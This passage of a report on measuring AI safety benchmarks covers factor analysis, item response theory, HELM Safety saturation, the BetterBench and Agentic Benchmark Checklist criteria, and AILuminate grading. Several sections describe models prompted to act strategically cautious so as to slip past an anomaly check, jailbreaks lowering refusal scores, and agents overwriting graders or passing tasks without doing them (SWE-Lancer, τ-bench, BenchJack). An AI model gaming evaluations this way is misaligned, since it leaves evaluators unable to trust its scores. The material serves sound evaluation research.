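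Some standard criteria indicate three factors and others two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only "at least two" as a robust conclusion. Truthfulness and refusal strictness are clearly separate, with a correlation of 0.01, but refusal strictness and contextual harm have a correlation of 0.65.

The three factors also match three types of scorer exactly, a problem the paper doesn't discuss. Do-Not-Answer was designed to test refusal but is grouped with TruthfulQA, and AdvBench consists of plainly harmful requests but is grouped with a set of health questions. Desai and colleagues found that sharing a scoring method predicted agreement between benchmarks better than sharing a subject, so the scorers may have produced part of this pattern. Rescoring the stored AdvBench answers with HarmBench's judge would test this with little extra work. If AdvBench then joined the refusal group, the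 third factor would probably be an effect of text matching. The opposition between refusal and over-refusal is less open to this objection, since language models judged all four benchmarks in that group.

### Short tests and unusual answer patterns

Once evaluators know each item's difficulty and discrimination, they can leave out the items that carry little information. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a 25-item test for each factor and tried the tests on models they hadn't used to choose the items. For refusal strictness, the typical error was 4.7 points with the chosen items and 6.2 with 25 random ones. For truthfulness, it was 4.1 and 4.8. Choosing the items barely reduced the error for contextual harm (6.5 and 6.7).

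Adaptive tests choose each item according to the model's earlier answers. A model that passes an item gets a harder one next, so the test includes few items that the model would almost certainly pass or fail. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptive items, or 1% to 3% of each benchmark, estimated the full scores with 18–34% less error than ten random items. The resulting rankings of models had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full-benchmark rankings. The advantage over random selection disappears as tests get longer, and with 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks tested.

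Short tests are good for frequent checks during development but poor for choosing between models with similar scores, because an error of 4 or 5 points is larger than many of the differences people want to detect.

The fitted statistical model can also help detect answer patterns that make a score suspect, such as passing the hard items but failing the easy ones, even when the total looks normal. To test this check, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. Some were told to do this on every item, and others only in their weakest category of harm or when a trigger phrase appeared. With the threshold set to flag 10% of normal models, the check caught 90% of runs with extra caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger, but only 35% of those with extra caution everywhere, because a uniformly cautious model has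 the same answer pattern as a normal but stricter model. Comparing the model's overall level with an earlier measurement, if one exists, catches most of these cases. The models in this test were following a simple prompt, and a model trained to evade the check might succeed.

The same records can show that a provider has changed a model without changing its name. One online model's results on TruthfulQA differed from its results two months earlier on 33.6% of items, when about 2% would have been normal. Two scores published under one model name may therefore come from different models.

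### Saturation in HELM Safety

Item response theory can't separate models on a benchmark that nearly all of them pass. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* identifies four datasets in HELM Safety that could measure a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Three of them (SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest) are saturated for the 81 models in the audit, and only HarmBench still separates the models.

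When Kaiyom and colleagues launched HELM Safety in 2024, they warned that the top models' scores suggested saturation. This is normal, since Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. HELM Safety averages five benchmarks equally, so a 30-point difference between two models on HarmBench becomes a 6-point difference overall if they tie on the other four.

A saturated safety benchmark can still be useful. SimpleSafetyTests contains requests that any model should refuse, and a failure on one of them is worth knowing about. The benchmark may also separate weaker models, but it can't show which of two strong models is safer.

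The usual remedy is to write harder items, but these don't always measure the same attribute. Kaiyom and colleagues also ran HarmBench with an automated jailbreak that adds text to each request. GPT-4 Turbo scored 89.8% on the plain requests and GPT-4o mini scored 84.9%, but on the altered requests GPT-4 Turbo fell to 60.2% and GPT-4o mini to 76.5%. If the jailbreak had only made the items more difficult, both scores would have dropped but the models would have kept their order. Resisting the jailbreak seems to be partly a separate behaviour, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that the harder version extends the old scale upwards.

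### Whether HarmBench measures one attribute

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* then examines whether a single level per model can explain the HarmBench results. HarmBench has three types of item: direct harmful requests, requests with a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The study hid a fifth of the results, fitted different statistical models to the rest, and compared how well each predicted the hidden results.

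The measure is log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the fitted model gave to the actual result. Lower is better, and e^(−log-loss) turns it back into a typical probability:

| Fitted model | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One level, two parameters per item | 0.470 | 63% |
| One level, equal discrimination for all items | 0.330 | 72% |
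| One level, with an added floor for each item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three levels, one per type of item | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven levels, one per category of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

The first row makes a single scale look worse than it is. The two-parameter model includes the equal-discrimination model as a special case, so it should fit the visible results at least as well. It fitted them much worse, which suggests that the fitting procedure failed. The fair comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258, where three levels did better in all five random splits of the data.

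Much of the improvement comes from the copyright items. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with how it handles dangerous requests. The estimated correlation between levels on direct and contextual requests was 0.785, while copyright levels had a correlation of 0.451 with direct requests and 0.603 with contextual ones. Without the copyright items, two levels still predicted better than one, but only slightly (0.278 against 0.293, or about 76% against 75% in typical probability). So there is strong evidence against mixing copyright with the rest, but much weaker evidence against combining direct and contextual requests. A user who doesn't care about copyright could reasonably treat the remaining items as one rough scale.

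### Items that behave differently by developer

If a benchmark measures a single attribute, two models with the same level of that attribute should have the same chance of passing any given item, whoever built them. An item that breaks this rule shows differential item functioning. The audit compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models to find such items.

It first sorted the models into three bands by their estimated level, then compared the developers within each band. If A and B are the numbers of OpenAI models that pass and fail an item in one band, C and D are the same numbers for Anthropic, and N is the total in the band, the combined odds ratio is

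Σ (A × D / N) / Σ (B × C / N).

An odds ratio near 1 means the developer makes no difference. Suppose 8 of 10 OpenAI models and 2 of 5 Anthropic models in a single band pass an item. The odds ratio is (8 × 3) / (2 × 2) = 6, so the item is much easier for OpenAI's models than for equally strict models from Anthropic. With groups this small, large ratios often arise by chance. The study therefore simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developer had no effect, and set the threshold so that only 5% of the sets contained any item above it.

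With one level per model, the test flagged 13 of the 398 items, and a second method flagged 17. With a separate level for each type of item, the counts fell to 1 and 2. The counts may have fallen because a single level matches models that aren't alike. A model that is strict on copyright and lax on direct requests can have the same overall level as one with the opposite pattern, and the two will then differ on many individual items. The separate levels might also hide real differences between developers, because the study estimated those levels from the same items it was testing.

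The test checks whether items have the same order of difficulty for two groups of models, regardless of any gap in average safety. Closed models were stricter, passing 78% of the items compared with 51% for open models, but the order of difficulty was the same for both groups, so the test flagged no items.

Items like these are also bad for linking. If two suites share ten items and several of them are unusually easy for one developer's models, the link will shift that developer's scores relative to everyone else's. An evaluator should check the shared items for this problem before linking the suites and drop any that have it.

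### Reporting several scales

These results support reporting a short profile for each model, with one scale for each behaviour that varies separately. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also recommend this, and suggest checking whether each new benchmark measures anything the existing ones don't.

However, the scales shouldn't simply be the factors. A factor describes how existing models tend to differ, which may not be what a user wants to know. Two invented models illustrate this:

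| | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Second model | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both models are equally strict on average, but only the first can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A profile should therefore show the two refusal rates separately, even though factor analysis puts them on one axis. For a chat model, adding truthfulness gives a profile of three numbers. An agent's profile needs other measures, such as resistance to prompt injection, because none of the eight benchmarks tests agents.

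Levels on a scale like θ are also hard to use for decisions, since an official can't tell whether 0.75 is safe enough. The formula can convert a level back into an expected score on a reference suite. With the easy and hard suites from the start of this section, a model at 0.75 would be expected to pass 97% of the easy items and 38% of the hard ones. If all the models in a comparison took the same items, the plain percentages are enough and no fitting is needed.

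### How far to trust the fitted scales

Item response theory normally relies on thousands of test-takers, but AI evaluators have at most a few hundred models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the effect of this small sample by fitting the same benchmark to two separate halves of their models. The 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half on AdvBench, and 38% on HarmBench. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. An evaluator who builds a short test without this step will choose many items that looked good only by chance.

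Many of the models also come from the same developers. Alibaba's Qwen models make up 36 of the 192 in the eight-benchmark study, and OpenAI and Anthropic account for 32 of the 81 in the HELM Safety audit. If training gives one developer's models a shared tendency, it can look like a general factor. Refitting with each developer left out in turn would show how much the results depend on any one developer.

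The factors depend on which benchmarks and models go into the analysis. Even for capability, the *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one study that found three factors with another that found only one. A different selection of safety benchmarks, especially one with agent tasks, would probably produce different factors from the three here. Unless the analysis adjusts for capability, some factors may also partly reflect general ability, as TruthfulQA's high correlation with capability suggests.

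Judge errors also affect the scale. A judge that is equally strict with every model mainly makes the items look harder. Linking through shared models largely corrects for this, because the estimated difficulties already include the judge's strictness. If a judge is stricter with one model, however, that model's level drops, and the fit would not reveal the error. The two judges in the HELM Safety data, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, are among the 81 models, so each helped to mark its own answers. The only way to find out how much this matters is still to have people label a sample of each model's answers.

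## Judging a benchmark's quality with the BetterBench criteria

Most of the checks so far need information that only a benchmark's makers can supply, such as the score that guessing would give or the results on each item. A benchmark's design and documentation are therefore worth checking before comparing its scores. In November 2024, a Stanford-led team published 46 criteria for doing this in *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024). *BetterBench* defines a high-quality benchmark as one that is interpretable, usable, and clear about its purpose and scope.

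### Where the criteria came from

Reuel and colleagues first reviewed the literature on benchmarks, including work on transistors, environmental quality and bioinformatics. They also interviewed more than 20 people, among them policymakers, AI researchers, model developers and model users. They turned the findings into concrete tasks for each stage of a benchmark's life.

The 46 criteria cover only practices that a benchmark's developers control and that the authors and interviewees agreed on. BetterBench gives unscored advice on practices that depend on context or that outsiders can't easily check. It lists problems that developers can't solve alone, such as companies training models on a benchmark's items, as open challenges.

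| Stage | Criteria | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 14 | Define the tested concept; give the human score |
| Implementation | 10 | Publish the evaluation code; provide a script that replicates the results |
| Documentation | 19 | Describe the limitations; report statistical uncertainty |
| Maintenance | 3 | Respond to users' reports of problems; name a contact person |

BetterBench also includes a retirement stage but has no criteria for it, because reviewers can't assess the retirement of a benchmark that is still in use.

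The paper includes a checklist for developers, which has only 40 items. Two of the six missing criteria matter for comparisons: how people labelled the data, and how well the items represent the situations the benchmark is about. (The summary for policymakers, Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), lists 11 implementation criteria, so its counts add up to 47.)

### How the scoring works

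For each criterion, reviewers give a benchmark 15 points for fully meeting it, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 if the benchmark's makers mention the issue without dealing with it, and 0 otherwise. The average excludes criteria that don't apply. At least two BetterBench authors reviewed each benchmark independently, using its official papers, websites and code, and then agreed on a score.

The score for a stage is the average over its criteria. Reuel and colleagues keep the design score separate and combine the other three stages into a usability score:

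usability = (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + n₃s₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃),

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the scores for implementation, documentation and maintenance, and n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of criteria that apply. They treat an average of 10 or more as the mark of a reasonably good benchmark.

A benchmark can average 10 or more and still have serious gaps. Documentation accounts for 19 of the 32 usability criteria, or 59% of the usability score when all the criteria apply. A benchmark that scores 5 for implementation, 15 for documentation and 10 for maintenance gets a usability score of (10 × 5 + 19 × 15 + 3 × 10) / 32 = 11.4, even though outsiders may be unable to run it.

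The same can happen in the design score. A benchmark with full marks on ten of the 14 design criteria and zero on the other four averages 10.7. Those four could be floors and ceilings, human performance, random performance and input sensitivity, which all help readers interpret a comparison. The marks for individual criteria are therefore more useful than the averages.

### The criteria that matter most for comparisons

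| Criterion | What earns full marks | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Defined concept | The makers name and define what they test | Comparing refusal of harmful requests with an agent's own misconduct because both are called "safety" |
| Differences from related benchmarks | They explain what the benchmark adds to each related one they mention | Treating two benchmarks as interchangeable because their titles are similar |
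| Floors and ceilings | They give both for every metric | Being impressed by a score that takes no skill, as with F1 on R-Judge |
| Random level | They give the score of random answers on every task | Reading 25% on a four-option test as partial success |
| Human level | They give people's score and explain how they measured it | Calling a model weak on items that people also fail |
| Guidance on reading scores | They describe how people should and should not use the scores | Approving an agent on the basis of a chat test |
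| Input sensitivity | They include several wordings with the same meaning and describe them | Mistaking a reaction to one wording for a lasting difference between models |
| Reported uncertainty | They test significance or estimate uncertainty for at least one model | Mistaking noise for a difference |
| Replication script | It reproduces all the results in the original paper | Comparing an old published score with a new one from a different set-up |

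Benchmark makers can earn the full 15 points for uncertainty by reporting error bars for only one model, or by stating that their benchmark gives identical results on every run. But a score that is identical on every run still has a margin of error, because the benchmark's items are only a sample of the possible ones.

Reuel and colleagues are mainly concerned with variation between runs. They advise benchmark makers to repeat each evaluation with different random seeds or temperatures and report the mean and variance. Changing the seed is safer, since changing the temperature also changes the behaviour under test.

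A benchmark that words each request in several ways to meet the input sensitivity criterion can also look more precise than it is, unless the evaluator treats the wordings of each request as one cluster.

### Versions and changing benchmarks

The unscored advice covers how to handle changes to a benchmark. For small changes, such as removing faulty prompts, Reuel and colleagues recommend marking the new version of the affected task. For large changes, they recommend releasing a new version of the whole benchmark, as when AgentBench moved from version 0.1 to 0.2.

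Even small changes to a benchmark can affect a comparison. Suppose a model fails 10 of 100 items, and the benchmark's makers then remove five of those ten as faulty. The model's score rises from 90% to 94.7%, although its answers are the same. Anyone comparing it with another model's score from the old version would first need to recalculate that score without the five items.

Different tests may share one benchmark name. According to AIMS's *HarmBench*, a page in a Stanford collection of benchmark data, the original HarmBench evaluation applies 16 attack methods to its requests and uses its own classifier as judge. The HELM Safety version sends the requests directly and uses a different judge. Anyone reporting a HarmBench score therefore needs to name the version, attack and judge.

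Makers also have to choose between static benchmarks, which keep the same items, and dynamic ones, which change them. Changing the items can slow saturation and make it harder for developers to train on the test, but it makes results from different dates less comparable. Reuel and colleagues leave the choice to the makers because it depends on the benchmark's purpose. The simplest way to compare two models on a dynamic benchmark is to run both on the same set of items.

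They also advise makers to design benchmarks that can reliably detect a 1% improvement. Few safety benchmarks are large enough for this. Under the assumptions of Miller's earlier example, detecting an improvement that small would take about 8,700 independent items.

In BetterBench, Reuel and colleagues also put resistance to gaming among their unscored advice. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers it in much more detail for agent benchmarks.

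### Results for 24 benchmarks

Reuel and colleagues applied the criteria to 24 benchmarks in 2024. Sixteen were for foundation models (large general-purpose models), and eight were for other kinds of AI, such as game-playing systems. The average scores were 10.8 for design, 6.2 for implementation, 10.1 for documentation and 9.6 for maintenance.

The benchmarks did worst on some of the criteria that matter most for comparisons. For 14 of the 24, the makers had neither run the same model several times nor reported any uncertainty. Seventeen had no script for easily replicating the original results, and another four had one for only some of them. MMLU, the widely used knowledge test, had the lowest overall score at 5.5, while the science test GPQA scored 11.0. Developers often reported both side by side without mentioning the difference in quality.

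These scores describe the benchmarks as they were in 2024, and the list includes few of the kinds of tests that developers now use for safety. It does include BBQ, TruthfulQA, MACHIAVELLI and version 0.5 of the MLCommons safety benchmark, the predecessor of AILuminate. The BetterBench website breaks down ratings by criterion and tags safety benchmarks. The team accepts new submissions and requests for reassessment, but in September 2026 the home page still described 24 assessed benchmarks, so anyone using a newer safety benchmark may have to apply the criteria themselves.

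*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence on whether safety benchmarks can be replicated. It covers 31 benchmarks for jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination, published between November 2022 and November 2024. Two researchers independently tried to run the code, allowing up to four hours for set-up and repairs. Only 39% of the benchmarks ran without changes, and only 16% had faultless installation instructions. The 39% figure appears to count the four benchmarks with no public code as failures, since 12 of 31 is 39%. Quality did not improve significantly over the two years.

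Broken code makes benchmark scores harder to compare because users repair it in different ways. For example, some benchmarks rely on OpenAI's software library without specifying a version, so a major update can stop them from running. Two papers may then report scores from slightly different tests under the same name. Chu and colleagues did not measure how much such repairs change the scores.

They found that benchmarks whose code ran as released had more citations, as did those with prominent authors. Standard ratings of code quality had no significant relation to citations, so a benchmark's popularity is a poor indicator of how well its code is written.

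### A worked example with AILuminate

AILuminate is a safety benchmark for chatbots from MLCommons, an industry-backed nonprofit. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which tests 12 categories of hazard with 12,000 hidden prompts. The marks below come from applying the BetterBench scoring guide to that paper and are not official ratings. Where the guide can be read two ways, the table gives both marks.

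| Criterion | What the paper contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Defined concept | Definitions of acceptable and unacceptable answers for each hazard | 15 |
| Differences from related benchmarks | General claims about its open process and long-term support, but little comparison with other safety benchmarks | 5 or 10 |
| Floors and ceilings | Thresholds for all five grades | 15 |
| Random level | None | 0 or not applicable |
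| Human level | None; the reference point is other AI models | 0 or not applicable |
| Guidance on reading scores | Suitable uses, and a warning that no result guarantees safety | 15 |
| Input sensitivity | Notes that the choice of prompts affects scores, but has no test with equivalent wordings | 5 |
| Reported uncertainty | Error bands for the judge's mistakes, but not for other sources of error | 10 or 15 |
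| Replication script | Public software, but a secret judge and secret official prompts | 0 or 5 |

AILuminate averages 7.2 on these criteria with the lower marks and 11.4 with the higher ones, so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether it passes the threshold of 10.

The full marks for floors and ceilings also don't reflect a problem with the grading scale. The top grade, "Excellent", requires at most 0.1% unsafe answers, but the other grades depend on the ratio of the model's unsafe rate to that of a reference system, which is based on the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 is "Good", from 1.5 to just under 3 is "Fair", and 3 or more is "Poor".

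A model that gives unsafe answers to 2% of the prompts gets "Good" if the reference rate is also 2%. If better small models later bring the reference down to 1%, the same model gets "Fair", and at 0.5% it gets "Poor". Ghosh and colleagues intend the standard to rise this way, but grades are therefore comparable only if they use the same reference.

The mark for uncertainty also needs care. The judge tends to flag safe answers as unsafe, and Ghosh and colleagues argue that this matters less for grades because it affects the reference system too. However, false alarms add roughly the same amount to both systems' unsafe rates, which pulls the ratio between them towards 1. In an invented example, a judge flags 95% of unsafe answers and 3% of safe ones. If a model's true unsafe rate is 1% and the reference's is 0.25%, the true ratio is 4, which is "Poor". The observed rates are 3.9% and 3.2%,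 a ratio of 1.2, which is "Good". Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the error band on a result can span several grades.

A random baseline is not very informative for this kind of test because random text is rarely harmful. A model that refuses everything would be a better baseline, and it would get "Excellent" if the judge made no errors. BetterBench has no criterion for this baseline.

The mark for replication is low because MLCommons deliberately keeps the judge secret, so that developers can't use it to filter their models' answers and get a perfect score. This means outsiders have to trust MLCommons to run the test properly. BetterBench is meant for public benchmarks, and Reuel and colleagues say that private ones need further work.

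The guidance on reading scores is probably the most useful part for a customer. The prompts imitate naive users and users who know basic ways around safeguards, but not expert attackers. This matters because, according to the 2026 AI Index from Stanford HAI, several leading models got "Good" or "Very Good" in standard use, but every model tested became less safe under jailbreak attempts.

### How much a high rating is worth

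Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the criteria equally is a weakness. In the usability score, adding a licence counts as much as reporting uncertainty. If all 32 criteria apply, either can raise the score by 15/32, or about half a point. Developers could therefore improve their rating by meeting only the easy criteria.

They reply that a benchmark that meets only the easy criteria is still better than one that meets none. This is a good reason for developers to use the checklist, since providing a contact address or a list of required software takes little time and saves users trouble. It is a weaker defence of using the average to choose between benchmarks, because having a licence can make up for a lack of error bars in the score.

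The grades are also coarse. Reuel and colleagues note that a benchmark gets 10 points whether it barely meets a criterion or almost fully meets it.

A different set of criteria can give a different picture. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, developed a rating called BenchRisk, and Reuel is one of the authors. It estimates how far a benchmark's makers have reduced the risk that users draw wrong conclusions, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPQA's BetterBench score is twice MMLU's, but on BenchRisk the two are almost level at 43 and 40. AILuminate gets 74, the highest of the 26 benchmarks, partly because its secrecy makes it last longer. (At least one BenchRisk author also worked on AILuminate.)

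McGregor and colleagues found no significant relation between BenchRisk and BetterBench ratings. They think this is because BenchRisk assumes that developers may game a benchmark and that users may not read the documentation, while BetterBench doesn't. But only about 14 benchmarks appear in both studies, so a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.5 to be significant, and a moderate relation may still exist. Such ratings also depend on judgement. When five reviewers applied BenchRisk to BBQ, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

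BetterBench's most important limit is that it doesn't test construct validity, the degree to which a benchmark measures what its makers say it measures. Reuel and colleagues leave that to experts in each field. Even if BBQ's documentation were perfect, its accuracy score might still partly reflect reasoning ability.

High ratings also don't make two benchmarks comparable. Two of the benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared could both get 15 points for clearly defining harm, even if their definitions were very different. With good documentation, a reader can see that the definitions differ, but still can't convert one score into the other. Reuel and colleagues write that most benchmarks give only a relative signal, from comparing models on the same benchmark.

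## Checking agent benchmarks with the Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The BetterBench criteria apply to any benchmark and mostly cover design and documentation. Agent benchmarks need closer checks because more can go wrong between the agent's work and its score. A program can score a multiple-choice answer by comparing it with the one correct letter. An agent works in an environment, such as a copy of a website or a code repository, and produces edited files, a changed database or a written report. Benchmark developers must keep that environment working and write a scorer that accepts every correct result and rejects all others.

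In July 2025, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, proposed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist (ABC). Its 43 checks draw on 17 widely used agent benchmarks, reports of faults in them, and the researchers' own experience of building benchmarks. Most of the checks serve two conditions:

- **Task validity:** an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark tests.
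- **Outcome validity:** the scorer gives a pass if and only if the agent has completed the task.

Suppose an agent's task is to cancel a flight under an airline's rules. Task validity fails if the agent can finish without knowing the rules, or if a broken booking page stops even a capable agent. Outcome validity fails if the scorer checks only whether the agent's reply contains the word "cancelled".

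### Task checks

The ten task checks cover tools (T.1 to T.3), the environment (T.4 to T.6) and the implementation (T.7 to T.10). UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* gives their full wording.

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| T.1 | The makers state the version of every tool |
| T.2 | Online services that the agent needs stay available |
| T.3 | The evaluation stops or handles the error if a service fails |
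| T.4 | No data from one run remains in the next |
| T.5 | The agent can't reach the correct answers |
| T.6 | The set-up doesn't change over time, so it uses no live websites |
| T.7 | The makers have verified the reference answers |
| T.8 | The makers have verified that each task is solvable |
| T.9 | A reference program can solve every task automatically |
| T.10 | The code has no loophole that lets an agent pass without doing the task |

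WebArena, a test of web navigation, has a tool flaw because its copy of Reddit limits how often a visitor can act, which can block an agent partway through a task. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, has an environment flaw because agents could overwrite the tests used to grade their work. BIRD, a test of writing database queries, has an implementation flaw. Its makers didn't fully verify the reference answers, and a later review of about 500 tasks found that roughly 12% were wrong.

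### Outcome checks

The 20 outcome checks depend on how the benchmark scores the agent's work, so only some of them apply to any one benchmark.

| What the scorer examines | What the checks require | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers (O.a to O.c) | Accept equivalent wordings, handle extra words and negation, resist guessing, and validate any language-model judge | WebArena's judge accepted a travel time of 53 minutes when the reference answer was 63 |
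| Code (O.d to O.f) | Verify the tests, vary the inputs, cover all relevant parts of the code, and give the same result on every run | KernelBench varied the numbers in its test inputs but not their shape or memory layout, so faulty programs passed |
| The state of the environment (O.g) | Accept every correct end state, look for changes elsewhere, and don't let trivial changes pass | OSWorld checks only the parts of the computer that the task concerns, so it can miss damage elsewhere |
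| Results of multistep reasoning (O.h and O.i) | State the required answer format, make guessing unlikely, and choose quality measures that agents can't exploit | The mathematics dataset MATH assumes that answers start with a particular label |

KernelBench tests whether agents can write correct and fast programs for graphics chips, and OSWorld tests whether they can operate ordinary desktop software.

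### Reporting checks

Benchmark makers can't remove every flaw, so the last 13 checks ask what they tell users. R.1 to R.6 ask them to:

- publish at least some of the data and the evaluation code
- guard against developers training on the test
- plan regular updates
- explain how the results relate to the ability in question
- say whether the benchmark tests a model or a complete agent.

Under R.7 to R.9, benchmark developers should describe the steps they took against flaws, discuss the flaws that remain, and estimate the effect of those flaws. Under R.10 to R.13, they should report statistical uncertainty, advice on interpreting flawed results, a non-AI baseline such as human experts, and the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

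Zhu and colleagues illustrate R.9 with BIRD, but their calculation probably corrects in the wrong direction. With a share e of wrong reference answers, they estimate an agent's true score as

e + (1 − 2e) × reported score.

With e = 11.65%, this formula lowers the leading entry's score from 74.9% to about 69%. However, if wrong reference answers reverse the verdict on both correct and incorrect queries, the formula converts a true score into a reported one. Solving it for the true score, as in the correction for judge errors, gives (74.9 − 11.65) / 76.7 = 82.5%. Anyone who copies this example should first work out whether the errors raise or lower the score.

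### Ten benchmarks in July 2025

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks, giving one point for each check that a benchmark met. They found task flaws in seven, outcome flaws in seven and reporting gaps in all ten. Six benchmarks reported a non-AI baseline, but only MLE-bench reported statistical significance and only GAIA reported a trivial baseline (a search engine).

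The project website for *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, gives the checklist's three parts equal weight, so its overall marks can hide serious gaps, as BetterBench's can. KernelBench gets 80% for task validity and 0% for outcome validity, with an overall mark of 44.6%. WebArena has almost the same overall mark (45.4%), but gets 40% for task validity and 50% for outcome validity.

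The researchers also measured the effect of several flaws:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes the tasks that are impossible by design | The lowest score is 38%, not 0% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without completing a job |
| KernelBench | The test inputs are too narrow | Correctness is about 31 points too high |
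| WebArena | The text matching and the judge accept wrong answers | Scores are 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, browser section | Websites have changed since the makers wrote the tasks | One agent's score is 28 points too low |

These figures measure different things. KernelBench's 31 points come from retesting programs that an AI system had written. SWE-Lancer's 100% is the score an agent could get by cheating, and it doesn't measure how often agents had cheated.

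τ-bench tests whether agents follow a company's rules when they deal with customers. Of its airline tasks, 38% involve a request that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the scorer passes these tasks if the database stays the same. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. An agent that scores 60% may have passed all of these tasks, either by recognising that the requests were forbidden or by doing nothing. If so, it solved only 22 of every 62 remaining tasks, or 35%.

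The OSWorld figure is close to a worst case. Thirteen of the 46 browser tasks (28%) were broken, so an agent can lose 28 percentage points on that section only if it would otherwise have passed all 13. Weaker agents lose less, and the effect on the whole benchmark is smaller.

It can also be unclear whether a flaw affects task validity or outcome validity. Zhu and colleagues use τ-bench's do-nothing agent as an example of a task-validity failure, but in their scoring they count it against outcome validity and give τ-bench 100% for task validity.

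### How flawed scorers distort comparisons

Errors in opposite directions can create a gap between scores on two suites. If two agents each complete 50% of their tasks, one would score 81% on a suite that overstates performance by 31 points, and the other would score 22% on a suite that understates it by 28 points. The same errors can also hide a gap, because an agent that completes 20% of the tasks on the first suite and one that completes 79% on the second would both score 51%.

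Error rates also differ between benchmarks in practice. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of these verdicts were wrong, because the agent had succeeded or the task was broken. The rate was 21.7% for WebArena and 0% for WorkArena, a test of office workflows. Two language models judged all 150 attempts, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every case on which the models disagreed.

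If agents scored 40% on both benchmarks, those rates would put the true WebArena score at 40 + 0.217 × 60 = 53%, while WorkArena's would stay at 40%. The rates are rough because each comes from only 23 or 24 attempts, and the Wilson interval for WebArena's rate runs from 10% to 42%. The audit also covered only failures, so it can't show how many passes were wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena accepts some wrong answers too. Without both error rates for the same agents, it's unclear whether its scores are too high or too low overall.

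### A repaired benchmark is a new scale

CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into web applications that have known security flaws. For one type of attack, the scorer looked for a certain command in the database log but didn't check that the database had run it. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated performance by 32.5 percentage points. They also found that agents could directly reach a server they were supposed to reach only through the application under attack. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10%.

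Scores from before and after these repairs aren't comparable. If one agent got 60% on the old version and another got 35% on the repaired one, the first flaw alone could account for the 25-point gap. Subtracting 32.5 points from every old score wouldn't make the scores comparable, because an agent that never tried the affected attack gained nothing from the flaw.

An evaluator could correct for the first flaw by rescoring the old runs, if the logs show which commands the database ran. The second flaw probably requires new runs, because agents that took the shortcut might have found a legitimate method without it.

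Developers now make such repairs themselves. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it covers allowed cheating, for example because the correct code remained in the project's history. The developer patched the benchmarks and reported scores from the patched versions. These scores are probably more trustworthy than scores from the official versions, but a table that includes both should warn readers that the versions differ.

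### Corrections since 2025

The 2025 results apply to the benchmarks as they were then. The project's code repository, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, lists a patch that stops the do-nothing agent from scoring 38% on τ-bench and another for OSWorld's 13 broken tasks. A published τ-bench or OSWorld score might come from before or after the benchmark's patch.

τ-bench and OSWorld also have newer versions, with problems of their own. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) audits the tools in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Dong and colleagues took their OSWorld sample from a corrected version called OSWorld-Verified, and still found that 10 of 57 failure verdicts were wrong. One task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. OSWorld 2.0 has much longer tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours, so the old error rates say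 little about it.

Newer audits have also found flaws that the checklist missed. In 2025, SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for fixing real software bugs, got full marks on the checklist for task validity and for verifying its tests. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI later examined a sample of the benchmark's tasks and found that more than half had flawed tests that could pass incorrect solutions.

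### Automated audits

Applying the checklist by hand takes expert time for every benchmark and new version, so researchers have begun to automate the work. Wang, Li and colleagues built BenchJack, in which a coding agent reads a benchmark's code, lists its weaknesses and tries to get the highest score without doing any tasks. BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks and found 219 flaws.

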